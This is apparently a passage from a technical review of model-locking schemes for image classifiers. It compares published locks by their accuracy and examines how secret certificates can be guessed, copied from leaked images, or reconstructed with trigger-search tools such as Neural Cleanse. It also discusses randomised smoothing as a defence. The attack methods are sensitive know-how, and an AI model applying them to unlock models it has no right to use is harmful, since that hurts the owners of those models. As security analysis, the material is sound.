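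Random wrong labels would be harder to find. If only 5% of the pictures have them, they look like the labelling mistakes found in many data sets. But on CIFAR-10 each wrong class would then have only about a 0.6% chance of being a given picture's label, so very little carry-over from certified pictures would be enough for the classifier to choose the right class. Hiding the false labels this well may therefore leave the classifier hardly locked.

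## What authorised users lose and what outsiders keep

A lock can fail by making the classifier less accurate for authorised users or by leaving it usable for outsiders. To check for both failures, a reader needs to compare authorised accuracy with an unlocked baseline and unauthorised accuracy with chance.

### Why the gap is not enough

Many papers report the gap between authorised users' accuracy and outsiders' accuracy, but two very different locks can have almost the same gap. The ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues locked on Tiny ImageNet has a gap of 47.3 points, and M-LOCK with random labels on traffic signs has one of 46.9. The Tiny ImageNet lock works fairly well, since authorised users get 53.0%, close to the baseline of 56.3%, and outsiders get only 5.8%. The traffic-sign lock still gives outsiders 49.4%. The gaps are similar because a gap can never be much larger than the baseline,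 and the Tiny ImageNet baseline is low.

The lock in *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) adds disruptive noise to some of the network's internal channels unless the input carries a credential. The paper divides the gap by the share of channels with noise and calls the result efficiency. Averaged over three image sets, efficiency is highest when only 20% of the channels get noise. But at that setting, the lock barely works on the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where outsiders still get 88.6% right.

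The papers also use different names for the same quantities.

| Name in the paper | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ActiveDaemon: accuracy drop of the original task | authorised accuracy minus baseline, so a loss is negative |
| ActiveDaemon: accuracy drop of protection | authorised minus unauthorised accuracy |
| LymphNode: accuracy gap | authorised minus unauthorised accuracy |
| ModelLock: unlocked performance | authorised accuracy |
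| ModelLock: locked performance | unauthorised accuracy |
| Authority Backdoor: clean accuracy | unauthorised accuracy |

On CIFAR-10, ActiveDaemon's baseline accuracy is 93.41%. Authorised users lose 1.05 percentage points, which leaves them with 92.36%. Unauthorised accuracy is 81.06 points lower than that, at 11.30%.

The conversion can change which lock looks best. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues write that their drop of protection is larger than that of the other methods. On the ImageNet selection it is 73.5 points, compared with 66.8 for M-LOCK. Starting with a better network adds 4.5 points to that 6.6-point lead and a smaller loss for customers adds 2.9, while outsiders' slightly higher accuracy against ActiveDaemon, 1.9% instead of 1.2%, takes off 0.7. (Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for the 1.9%.) On CIFAR-10 the claim is wrong even by the paper's own measure,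 because a lock by Fan and colleagues has a larger drop, 82.9 points against 81.1.

### The locks side by side

Each cell below gives baseline, authorised and unauthorised accuracy, in per cent. The Authority Backdoor figures come from Yang and colleagues. The ModelLock figures come from Gao and colleagues and are all for the oil-pastel edit. The five rows in between are converted from the comparison in the ActiveDaemon paper. Fan and colleagues' lock changes the network's structure, ChaoW encrypts its weights, and ADIP uses slightly perturbed images as certificates. In the ImageNet column, Authority Backdoor used the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the others used 400 classes of the full set.

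| Lock and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet selection | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance accuracy* | *10* | *1* | *2.3* | *0.5 or 0.25* | *2.7* |
| Authority Backdoor, ResNet-18 | 94.2 / 94.1 / 6.0 | 76.4 / 69.9 / 13.7 | 99.1 / 98.6 / 9.4 | 56.3 / 53.0 / 5.8 | |
| Authority Backdoor, ResNet-50 | 94.2 / 94.1 / 6.0 | 76.3 / 72.6 / 14.5 | 98.6 / 98.4 / 7.8 | 58.5 / 57.2 / 5.9 | |
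| Authority Backdoor, VGG-16 | 93.4 / 91.6 / 8.3 | 72.0 / 68.6 / 10.9 | 98.9 / 98.1 / 10.1 | 49.1 / 46.9 / 2.1 | |
| Authority Backdoor, transformer | 85.3 / 85.2 / 6.5 | 61.1 / 59.1 / 12.9 | 97.6 / 95.9 / 11.4 | 41.1 / 37.6 / 1.3 | |
| Fan and colleagues | 93.3 / 92.9 / 10.0 | 72.1 / 71.4 / 1.2 | | 69.5 / 66.7 / 1.2 | |
| ChaoW | 70.8 / 70.8 / 35.9 | 68.2 / 68.2 / 21.9 | | 69.8 / 69.8 / 14.5 | |
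| ADIP | 92.6 / 92.1 / 11.7 | 70.0 / 68.4 / 1.0 | 98.2 / 95.9 / 2.6 | | |
| M-LOCK | 89.8 / 88.8 / 10.5 | 69.0 / 67.9 / 2.5 | 98.2 / 95.8 / 3.0 | 72.3 / 68.0 / 1.2 | |
| ActiveDaemon | 93.4 / 92.4 / 11.3 | 73.8 / 72.9 / 2.3 | 98.7 / 96.0 / 2.9 | 76.7 / 75.4 / 1.9 | |
| ModelLock, MAE transformer | 98.8 / 98.0 / 0.0 | | | | 93.0 / 92.1 / 15.1 |
| ModelLock, SwinV2 transformer | 99.5 / 98.8 / 0.0 | | | | 95.1 / 94.0 / 16.3 |
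| ModelLock, SimCLR ResNet-50 | 98.1 / 97.3 / 0.0 | | | | 87.2 / 85.5 / 11.3 |
| ModelLock, SimCLR ResNet-152 | 98.5 / 97.8 / 0.0 | | | | 87.5 / 85.7 / 11.0 |

Results on Gao and colleagues' other three datasets were similar. Authorised users lost 0.2 to 1.1 points of accuracy on STL-10, 1.0 to 2.3 on Cars and 2.8 to 3.6 on Food-101, and outsiders' accuracy never exceeded 1.7%.

On CIFAR-10, most locks lowered authorised users' accuracy by about a percentage point or less. With Authority Backdoor on ResNet-18, authorised users lost 0.1 points and outsiders kept 6.0% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, authorised users of the same locked network lost 6.5 points and outsiders kept 13.7%, nearly fourteen times chance. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, authorised users lost 3.6 points and outsiders kept 14.5%.

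To compare sets with different chance levels, one can ask how much of the network's skill above chance the outsider keeps:

share kept = (unauthorised − chance) / (baseline − chance)

For Authority Backdoor's ResNet-18, this is 17% on CIFAR-100, 9% on Tiny ImageNet, 7% on traffic signs and slightly below zero on CIFAR-10. Customers lose nothing under ChaoW, but outsiders keep 43% of the skill on CIFAR-10.

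Averages over image sets can hide failures, just as the gap does. When Gao and colleagues locked SwinV2 by adding a baseball to the background, outsiders averaged 14.3% accuracy over five sets, but that average includes 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on Pets.

### Why CIFAR-100 is harder for Authority Backdoor

The two CIFAR sets differ in several ways at once. Both have 50,000 training pictures of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so it has a tenth as many examples of each. It is also harder to begin with, as the baseline shows.

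The network's failure to detect the certificate patch probably doesn't explain the accuracy that authorised users lose. To account for the 6.5-point loss on CIFAR-100, the network would have to miss about 10% of patches, compared with only about 0.1% on CIFAR-10. These rates should be similar, because the patch should be equally visible in both datasets.

The number of classes cannot fully explain the result either. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same 500 training pictures per class, yet the ResNet-18 lost only half as much accuracy there for authorised users, and outsiders kept less. (Its pictures are larger, and there are twice as many in total.) ActiveDaemon provides stronger evidence. It also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but authorised users lost only 0.9 points and outsiders were left with 2.3% accuracy. With random labels, which are close to Yang and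 colleagues' rule, the figures were 1.5 points and 2.8%. So a ResNet-18 trained on a hundred classes with 500 examples of each does not have to produce a poor lock. Something in Authority Backdoor's recipe must contribute, but the two recipes differ in the certificate, possibly in the stamped share and in the weight on false labels, and no experiment has varied these one by one.

The effect of network capacity is easier to isolate, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have almost the same baseline on CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 lost 2.8 points less there, and it also lost less on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because a small network has trouble storing both the task and the lock. But outsiders kept at least as much accuracy with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and a still larger network didn't consistently reduce the loss. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-152 lost slightly less than ResNet-50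 on two of the five datasets and slightly more on the other three. Those networks were pretrained, so ResNet-50 may already have had all the capacity it needed.

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) applies its secret key to the signals inside the network instead of to the picture. With a small transformer on CIFAR-10, authorised accuracy was 75.5%. Yan puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 points and also suspects limited capacity, attributing the loss partly to the extra work of the lock. However, Yan only estimated the unlocked accuracy, at 80% to 84%, and did not measure it. The network also trained for only 20 passes and spent about half of its training steps on the lock, so it may have needed more time.

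Another of Yan's experiments varies only what the network learns to do with a wrong key. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with no training on wrong keys gave customers 89.8% accuracy. Training it to spread its probabilities evenly over the ten classes for wrong keys reduced customers' accuracy to 79.2%, and people with a wrong key still got 64.4%. Training it to choose an eleventh "reject" class instead gave customers 90.3% and everyone else 0%. According to Yan, the even spread conflicts with the sharp, confident answers that customers need, whereas the reject class leaves the scores of the ten real classes alone.

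Random wrong labels also train the network towards a nearly even spread, over 99 classes on CIFAR-100, so the same conflict may have hurt Authority Backdoor. But ActiveDaemon's small loss with random labels suggests that the conflict is avoidable. Yan also derives an upper limit on how often a network with a reject class can still give the right answer when the key is wrong. For a given amount of training, the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, so it is about 90 times looser for 100 classes than for ten. The limit therefore allows for weaker locks on CIFAR-100 but doesn't predict them.

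The effect of pretraining alone remains untested. ModelLock's pretrained networks lost less than a point on CIFAR-10, but they also had a different certificate, a different stamped share and an added class. To find the cause, an owner could lock the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the same pictures merged into 20 classes, and on CIFAR-10 with all its classes but only 500 pictures in each. These tests would vary the number of classes and the number of examples separately.

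Locking may not cause all of the loss. An oil-pastel effect can blur the details that distinguish two dishes in Food-101, so a normal network trained and tested only on edited pictures might lose just as much. Gao and colleagues don't report that comparison. The effect seems to matter more when the network has to locate objects precisely. They also locked networks that draw boxes and outlines around objects in street scenes, and measured average precision, which depends on finding the objects and placing the outlines accurately. Outsiders scored less than 0.01, but customers' scores with the smaller network fell from 0.438 to 0.388 for boxes and from 0.386 to 0.335 for outlines, a loss of 11% to 13%.

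### When is a locked model useless?

Whether a locked model is worth stealing depends on how it compares with the thief's alternatives, although chance accuracy is a convenient target for the lock. Anyone can download a pretrained network and train it on public pictures of cats and dogs, so a locked model that gets 48.5% of Pets right has little value, even though that is far above chance. If the model was trained on private medical data, there may be no free alternative, and a much weaker model could still be worth stealing.

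A locked classifier's usefulness to a thief also depends on how the thief uses its answers. A classifier that is right 13.7% of the time on CIFAR-100 is too inaccurate for labelling single pictures. But if someone has fifty pictures that all show the same unknown kind of object, the right class should come up about seven times. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each of those should come up less than once on average, so the most common answer should be the right one. Real errors are less evenly spread, and nobody seems to have tested this on a locked model.

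Gao and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment shows how much of a classifier's performance can remain after locking. ChestX-ray14 contains X-rays, each labelled with up to 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a network that always answers "no" has high accuracy. Researchers therefore use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each finding, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

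| Pretrained network | Baseline | Authorised | Unauthorised | Share of skill above 0.5 that outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE transformer | 0.840 | 0.827 | 0.702 | 59% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.621 | 35% |

Gao and colleagues argue that a fall of 10% is substantial for 14 findings and count this as effective locking. The lower of the two locked scores is 66.2% in their text but 0.621 in their table. Their conclusion is hard to accept because an outsider keeps more than half of the transformer's ability to rank patients. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 20% of healthy patients. The unlocked transformer would then catch 71% of the sick ones, the locked one 46% and random scores 20%. The locked model is unfit for diagnosis, but it could still help decide which X-rays a doctor looks at first.

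The locked transformer's average score of 0.70 is not far behind a research result published in 2017. *CheXNet* (2017), which describes a network for detecting pneumonia, lists the scores of the group that released the data set that year. Their network reached 0.609 for infiltration, 0.716 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 0.784 for effusion and 0.807 for an enlarged heart. *Using Radiomics as Prior Knowledge for Thorax Disease Classification and Localization* (2020) adds 0.708 for consolidation and 0.835 for oedema. These six scores average 0.74. The comparison is loose because the transformer's 0.70 is an average over all 14 findings, perhaps on a different selection of patients.

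The lock on Pets may be weak because there were too few false labels, but that can't explain the weak lock on the X-rays. The full data set has 112,120 X-rays, and 5% of even the training part would be several thousand. A more likely reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lock lowers an ordinary X-ray's score for a disease by the same amount for every patient, the network may never report the disease, but the patients stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. Gao and colleagues lock classifiers with an added class, which a network can learn largely as this kind of shift. Their locked classifiers have near-zero accuracy on other image sets, but a measure of ranking might show that a similar amount of information survives there.

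### When a customer's certificate fails

Most locks give no warning when a customer's certificate is damaged, which could be dangerous on the road. In the M-LOCK preprint, Ren and colleagues suggest using a custom scratch on the lens of a vehicle's camera as the certificate, so that the software works only with that camera. If mud covered the scratch or a garage replaced the lens, the classifier would be locked while the car was moving. Under the fixed-class rule, it might classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign.

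Even with intact certificates, ActiveDaemon lowered accuracy on traffic signs from 98.7% to 96.0%, which roughly tripled the error rate from 1.3% to 4.0%. If one certificate in a hundred also failed, the error rate would rise to 4.9%. Such failures are unlikely to be spread evenly. A dirty lens affects every sign until someone cleans it, so a driver-assistance system that checks several frames of the same sign would get the same wrong answer each time.

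How often certificates fail depends on their form, and Pei and colleagues give the clearest measurements. LymphNode's credential is a set of tiny changes to the picture that JPEG compression easily destroys, but the software can adjust the credential repeatedly until it survives compression.

| JPEG quality | Credentials accepted after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.6% | 99.8% |
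| 70 | 2.3% | 98.4% |
| 60 | 0.0% | 85.6% |

At quality 60, one in seven customer pictures still fails after 50 rounds. On CIFAR-10, LymphNode's ResNet-18 gets 94.5% with a valid credential and 10.6% without one when all channels carry noise. The customer's accuracy would therefore be about 82% (0.856 × 94.5 + 0.144 × 10.6), even though the paper's main results show no loss for authorised users. Pei and colleagues also warn that storing the network's numbers in 8 bits, a common way to fit it on a small device, may distort or erase the credential.

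An added class works as a refusal only if the customer's software treats it as an alarm. Yan tried a separate output that estimates whether the key is wrong. It gave about 0.98 for unauthorised inputs and 0.006 for authorised ones, but the ordinary answers stayed 86% correct with a wrong key, so the output flags unauthorised use without preventing it. An owner could add such an output to a classifier that also gives false answers when the key is wrong.

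A refusal gives attackers little help, because anyone with a few labelled pictures can already detect a wrong certificate by checking the classifier's answers. Customers can use the same check. Each time it starts, a car could stamp and classify a stored picture of a known sign, which would detect a missing certificate or a broken device, but not a dirty lens.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

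Most of these results come from small images in standard datasets, with the X-rays and street scenes as the main exceptions. Few experiments show how much results vary between training runs. Ren and colleagues give margins for M-LOCK but not the number of runs behind them, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues give margins for their main results.

Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. With 10,000 test pictures and 94% accuracy, the random choice of pictures alone gives a margin of about half a point either way, so Authority Backdoor's 0.1-point loss on CIFAR-10 can't be distinguished from no loss. The 6.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be explained this way. The 2.8-point difference between the losses of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is less certain, because M-LOCK's authorised accuracy on CIFAR-100 had margins of up to 1.8 points.

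None of these papers describes a lock in commercial use, and there seems to be no public account of one. There are therefore probably no published figures on how often paying customers' certificates fail in practice, or how long customers take to notice. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* describes model locking as a relatively small family of methods, and such preventive safeguards as much less developed than proofs of ownership.

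## Whether the certificate can be guessed, copied or reconstructed

The lock protects the classifier only while the certificate stays secret. An attacker who can only query the classifier has to guess the certificate. One who has obtained some certified images can try to copy it from them, and one who has a copy of the network can search for a pattern that unlocks it.

### Guessing

Guessing a colour patch exactly is infeasible. A 3×3 patch has 27 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10⁶⁵ possible patches. But the classifier may accept patches that merely resemble the real one, and nobody seems to have measured how many. If it accepts any patch with the right pixels bright and the others dark, there are only 2⁹, or 512, patterns to try in a given position. Five labelled pictures are enough to test each one. With the right patch, a classifier with 90% authorised accuracy gets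 at least four of the five right 92% of the time, while one at chance accuracy for ten classes does so about once in 2,000 tries. The whole search would take about 2,600 queries. An owner might notice that many on a paid service, but a thief can run them privately in moments.

To test whether ActiveDaemon's certificate can be guessed, Ren and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the test pictures. Accuracy was 10.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.25% on the ImageNet selection, no better than with no certificate. The test is weak because the training set included noisy pictures with false labels, which may have taught the classifier to reject this kind of guess.

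The results with partial certificates are more worrying than the paper suggests, because the classifier still reaches about 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than twice chance. If accuracy rises gradually as a guess improves, the certificate is easier to find, since an attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer.

A better guess would be noise from an encoder that the outsider has trained. ActiveDaemon's certificates depend on a user's text, and there are 2⁶⁴ possible texts, but the classifier does not require a particular one. Ren and colleagues tried eighteen random texts on ImageNet, and each gave an accuracy within two points of the baseline. The protection therefore depends on keeping the encoder secret, and it may be a weak secret. An encoder trained on one set of pictures also works for others: the CIFAR-100 classifier reached 70.5% accuracy with one trained on ImageNet. The code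 is public, so an outsider could train an encoder of the same design on public pictures. There seems to be no published test of this.

Gao and colleagues made a more serious attempt to guess ModelLock's prompt, assuming that the attacker knows the diffusion model and its settings but not the text. They tested a Pets classifier locked with the oil-pastel effect, trying random objects, painting styles, ordinary photo adjustments, meaningless strings and an empty prompt. These edits gave 62.8% accuracy on average, compared with 15.1% for unedited pictures and 92.1% for the right prompt. The classifier apparently responds largely to traces that the diffusion model leaves in any picture it edits. Locks that add an object to the background were even easier to open.

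Gao and colleagues' remedy is to alter the diffusion model with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes the images it produces. When the attacker had the standard diffusion model but not the LoRA, random prompts gave only 6.5%. However, they recommend downloading a ready-made LoRA from a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The attacker then has to find out which public LoRA the owner picked, and could start with the most popular ones. An owner who trained a LoRA privately would avoid this problem.

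The owner can also train the classifier to reject certificates that are almost right. In IDEA, Xu and colleagues hide a string of bits in each authorised picture. They train one network to answer correctly for the right string, a second to answer at random for ordinary pictures, and a third to answer at random for pictures with a wrong string, using a different wrong string each time. They then train a classifier to imitate all three. ModelLock does not train on wrong certificates, though an owner could easily add this by editing some pictures with wrong prompts and giving them false labels.

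### Copying from leaked pictures

A fixed patch offers almost no protection once a few certified pictures leak. The opponent can find the pixels that have the same colour in every picture and paste them onto other pictures. If the pattern is blended in instead, averaging the leaked pictures reveals it, because the differences between the photographs tend to cancel out while the pattern stays.

Subtler patterns that vary from picture to picture, such as warping, are not much safer. Gao and colleagues point out that these patterns have only a few adjustable settings, so an opponent who recognises the type of pattern can recover the settings by trying combinations.

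The researchers also tested what happens if pictures edited for ModelLock leak. They showed ten edited pictures of pets to GPT-4V, asked it for prompts that might have produced them, and tried five of its suggestions against each of two locked classifiers.

| Prompts suggested by GPT-4V | Accuracy without a LoRA | Accuracy with the owner's LoRA unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| Second | 71.3% | 61.3% |
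| Third | 68.0% | 30.3% |
| Fourth | 63.2% | 7.9% |
| Fifth | 60.5% | 7.7% |
| Average | 68.5% | 37.2% |

Gao and colleagues treat the averages as evidence that ModelLock is robust, but an attacker with a few labelled pictures can test all five prompts and keep the best. The best prompt, for a "pastel and neon color blend", did almost as well against the LoRA as without it, while one for an oil-painting effect gave 7.7%. An attacker could also ask for hundreds of prompts instead of five, and could ask a newer model than GPT-4V.

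According to Gao and colleagues, the prompt is hard to recover without pairs of original and edited pictures. Such pairs could leak if customers submit photographs they have already published elsewhere. An opponent could then train an image-editing network to turn the originals into the edited versions without knowing the prompt. Pairs might also let an opponent imitate ActiveDaemon's encoder, although copying its noise from one picture to another fails. No one has published a test of either imitation.

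Sutton and colleagues, who make locks by editing weights, accept that no scheme with a key can guarantee security after the key leaks. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of use, as banks do. This works because an ordinary picture is very unlikely to contain the key by accident, so a sudden rise in certified pictures is suspicious. But the owner can only watch a service that runs on the owner's computers, so a thief who has both the model and the certificate can use them elsewhere without leaving a record.

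### What heat maps give away

Someone with a copy of the network can also check which part of a picture it relies on. Grad-CAM heat maps of M-LOCK's network highlight the place where the certificate is missing, and Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in ADIP. An opponent who sees this in many pictures can guess where the certificate belongs without having seen it.

The clue is of limited value because it shows the certificate's position but not its pattern, and in a convolutional network the exact position may hardly matter. Such maps also don't always show a position. Sutton and colleagues made a similar map for a convolutional classifier whose hidden detector accepts a patch anywhere in the picture. On a picture without the patch, the map revealed nothing. ActiveDaemon's maps always highlight the object, so they don't show where to search either. But an opponent with a copy has a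 stronger method that doesn't need a map.

### Searching a copy for a pattern

Some tools for detecting ordinary backdoors reconstruct the trigger. A well-known one, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the network assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor for that class.

Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their locked ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The anomaly score was 1.3, below the detection threshold of 2.0, and the best pattern it found gave 31.1% accuracy. PixelBackdoor, a newer tool that changes individual pixels directly, gave 34.8% on the same network and 36.9% on a transformer. On traffic signs, its patterns gave about 7%, less than the locked networks scored with no pattern.

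The tools fail because they look for a pattern that leads to a single class, whereas a certificate has to restore correct predictions for all classes. A pattern that fully met Neural Cleanse's search goal would make the classifier give the same answer for every image and score 10% on CIFAR-10. The scores of 31% to 37% suggest that the tools partly unlocked the classifier by accident.

Yang and colleagues then gave the search the right goal, high accuracy over all classes. The program starts with a pattern and a mask, which determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. It keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the pattern and mask, much as training adjusts weights, to lower the error on ordinary pictures with their true labels. A penalty keeps the mask small. The opponent no longer has to find a working pattern by chance, because the program calculates at each step which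 changes would lower the error.

The first number in each cell is the accuracy with the real certificate and the second is the accuracy with the reconstructed pattern, in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.1 / 94.3 | 69.9 / 68.4 | 98.6 / 97.6 | 53.0 / 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 / 94.1 | 72.6 / 72.2 | 98.4 / 98.4 | 57.2 / 47.5 |
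| VGG-16 | 91.6 / 90.0 | 68.6 / 64.7 | 98.1 / 98.5 | 46.9 / 33.2 |
| Transformer | 85.2 / 86.2 | 59.1 / 57.9 | 95.9 / 96.1 | 37.6 / 9.4 |

On the first three image sets, the reconstructed pattern worked almost as well as the real certificate. The search did worse on Tiny ImageNet, but still recovered most of the accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The other two networks may have needed only a longer search or a different starting point, so the weaker result gives the owner little reassurance. The certificate comes from a hardware device, but that didn't prevent the reconstruction, because the classifier receives only pixels.

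Yang and colleagues report two figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 94.26% in their table and 91.84% in the text, possibly because they ran the search more than once with different penalties on the mask. They took the labelled pictures for the search from the same test set they used to measure accuracy, so the results may be slightly too high. They don't report how many labelled pictures the search needs, which matters most for private data such as medical scans, because a thief may have very few.

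ActiveDaemon seems to have done better. Ren and colleagues report that reconstructed certificates gave at most 47.7% accuracy on ImageNet. They describe the locked models as still unworkable with these patterns, but 47.7% is nearly two thirds of the 75.4% that customers get and about 190 times chance. They give very little detail on the search for the patterns. They mention a ResNet-18, although their ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50, and don't say whether they looked for one pattern for all pictures or a separate one for each. They also ran the search on M-LOCK and ADIP but give no accuracy for either, so there is no direct comparison between fixed and changing certificates.

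ActiveDaemon may resist better because its certificates differ from picture to picture. A search for a single pattern, like the one Neural Cleanse ran on Authority Backdoor, is therefore poorly suited to it. A more suitable attack would train a small network to add noise to each picture, adjusting it until the locked classifier answers correctly. Until someone tries this, the 47.7% that one loosely described attack achieved can't be treated as a ceiling for all attacks.

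### Substitute certificates

The search can succeed with any pattern that works, even if it isn't the owner's certificate. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the values of the reconstructed mask added up to 3.71, equivalent to fewer than four fully replaced pixels, while the real certificate covers nine. The two patterns also look different in Yang and colleagues' side-by-side comparison.

Substitute patterns can also trigger ordinary backdoors. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built new triggers without the original trigger or the training data. They made each poisoned classifier less sensitive to small changes by adding noise to many copies of an input, removing most of the noise with a second network, and taking a majority vote over the classifier's outputs. They then altered test pictures until this steadier version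 misclassified them, and patches of unusual colour appeared. A person cropped a suspicious patch, or made a plain square in its colour, and used that as a trigger on the original classifier.

On one classifier with five ImageNet classes, the original trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer for 72.6% of pictures, and the best substitute for 89.2%. The best substitutes also beat the original on the other five ImageNet classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested. Random crops from the same altered pictures succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time, so the person's choice mattered. That person did not need to be an expert, since five volunteers who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors made triggers that worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers. Their patches caused errors only 6% of the time on classifiers without a backdoor, which suggests that the poisoning created the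 weakness.

A later method, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), recovers a working trigger from a single picture and needs no mask.

These experiments all concern backdoors that lead to one class. A substitute certificate must restore every class and leave the object visible, so there may be fewer of them. But Yang and colleagues' search shows that a locked network can accept at least one pattern that is smaller than the real certificate and looks different from it. Security therefore depends much less on the number of possible certificates than on the share of them the network accepts and how easily a search can find an accepted one.

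### Randomised smoothing and its price

Yang and colleagues respond to their own attack with randomised smoothing, a technique for making a classifier's answers provably stable against small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g in terms of an ordinary classifier f:

g(x) = the class that f(x + ε) gives most often

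Here x is the picture and ε is random Gaussian noise whose typical size per pixel value is σ. In practice, a program makes many noisy copies of the picture, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If that answer is very common, a small change to the picture can't overturn the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

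where p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The runner-up can't have more than the remaining share, 1 − p_A, and with that value the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

If σ is 0.9 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, R is 0.9 × 1.28, or 1.15. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Cohen and colleagues give the example that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

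To smooth their lock, Yang and colleagues add noise to all the training pictures, certified and ordinary. The certificate is still a patch, but the network learns to recognise it through the noise. The next table lists σ, then the percentage accuracy on certified pictures, ordinary pictures and pictures with the reconstructed pattern.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
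| ResNet-18 | σ 0.9: 78.5 / 14.3 / 14.2 | σ 1.5: 62.8 / 14.6 / 14.2 | σ 1.4: 18.5 / 12.2 / 12.9 |
| ResNet-50 | σ 0.9: 79.0 / 13.4 / 13.4 | σ 1.15: 71.4 / 17.8 / 8.5 | σ 1.9: 15.6 / 6.1 / 10.8 |
| VGG-16 | σ 0.9: 79.4 / 14.6 / 14.3 | σ 1.4: 59.6 / 13.8 / 14.2 | σ 1.6: 15.8 / 6.1 / 9.9 |
| Transformer | σ 0.48: 60.9 / 32.0 / 28.1 | σ 0.55: 75.2 / 30.2 / 30.0 | σ 0.15: 23.5 / 1.8 / 1.1 |

This makes the classifier much less accurate for customers. With ResNet-18, their accuracy falls by 16 points on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it falls from 98.6% to 62.8%, and on Tiny ImageNet from 53.0% to 18.5%. Yang and colleagues call the loss "modest", which hardly fits these figures. If the owner takes the vote as Cohen and colleagues define it, customers also need far more computing power, because the network has to classify many noisy copies of each picture.

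Noise also weakens the lock against people who don't try to break it. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures rises from 6.0% to 14.3% with ResNet-18 and from 6.5% to 32.0% with the transformer. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18, a customer's accuracy is only six percentage points higher than that of an outsider with no certificate.

A smaller σ reduces accuracy less for authorised customers but leaves the classifier vulnerable to the attack. With σ at 0.4 on CIFAR-10, authorised accuracy was 86.2%, and the reconstructed pattern still gave 54.5% accuracy.

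### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues call the smoothed lock "provably secure" in the abstract of their conference talk, but only "secure" in the abstract published with the paper. The second wording is safer. The guarantee is that no change smaller than R will alter the classifier's answer to a particular picture, so no pattern that small can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The real certificate does, so it must be at least as large as R for every picture it unlocks. The guarantee can't rule out that other patterns of that size would also work.

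If all 27 colour values in a 3×3 patch change from black to full brightness or the reverse, the size of the change is √27, or about 5.2. At half that contrast, the size is 2.6, which is still more than twice the radius of 1.15.

The reconstructed pattern may lie outside the radius too. Its mask adds up to 3.71 and each pixel has three colour values, so the pattern can measure at most √(3 × 3.71), or about 3.3. To guarantee that a pattern of that size fails when σ is 0.9, about 99.99% of the noisy copies would have to get the same wrong answer.

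Yang and colleagues don't state the scale on which they measure the noise. Many training programs rescale pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the range for CIFAR-10 about four times as wide. If theirs did, the full-contrast patch would measure about 21 against the radius of 1.15, and the guarantee would cover even less.

Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof can extend the guarantee to patterns larger than R if only p_A and p_B are known. For any change larger than R, some classifier has the same vote shares and gives a different answer. Smoothing therefore provides no evidence about whether a thief will find a larger pattern that works, but the experiments with substitute triggers give reason to expect that such patterns exist.

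Authority Backdoor's random wrong labels make this worse, because they give nine classes similar scores on an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture, so the votes may be split. If the leading class gets 30% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, R is only 0.14. A fixed false label would produce more decisive votes and a larger radius. Yang and colleagues don't report the vote shares or the radii, so readers can't check how many pictures have a useful guarantee.

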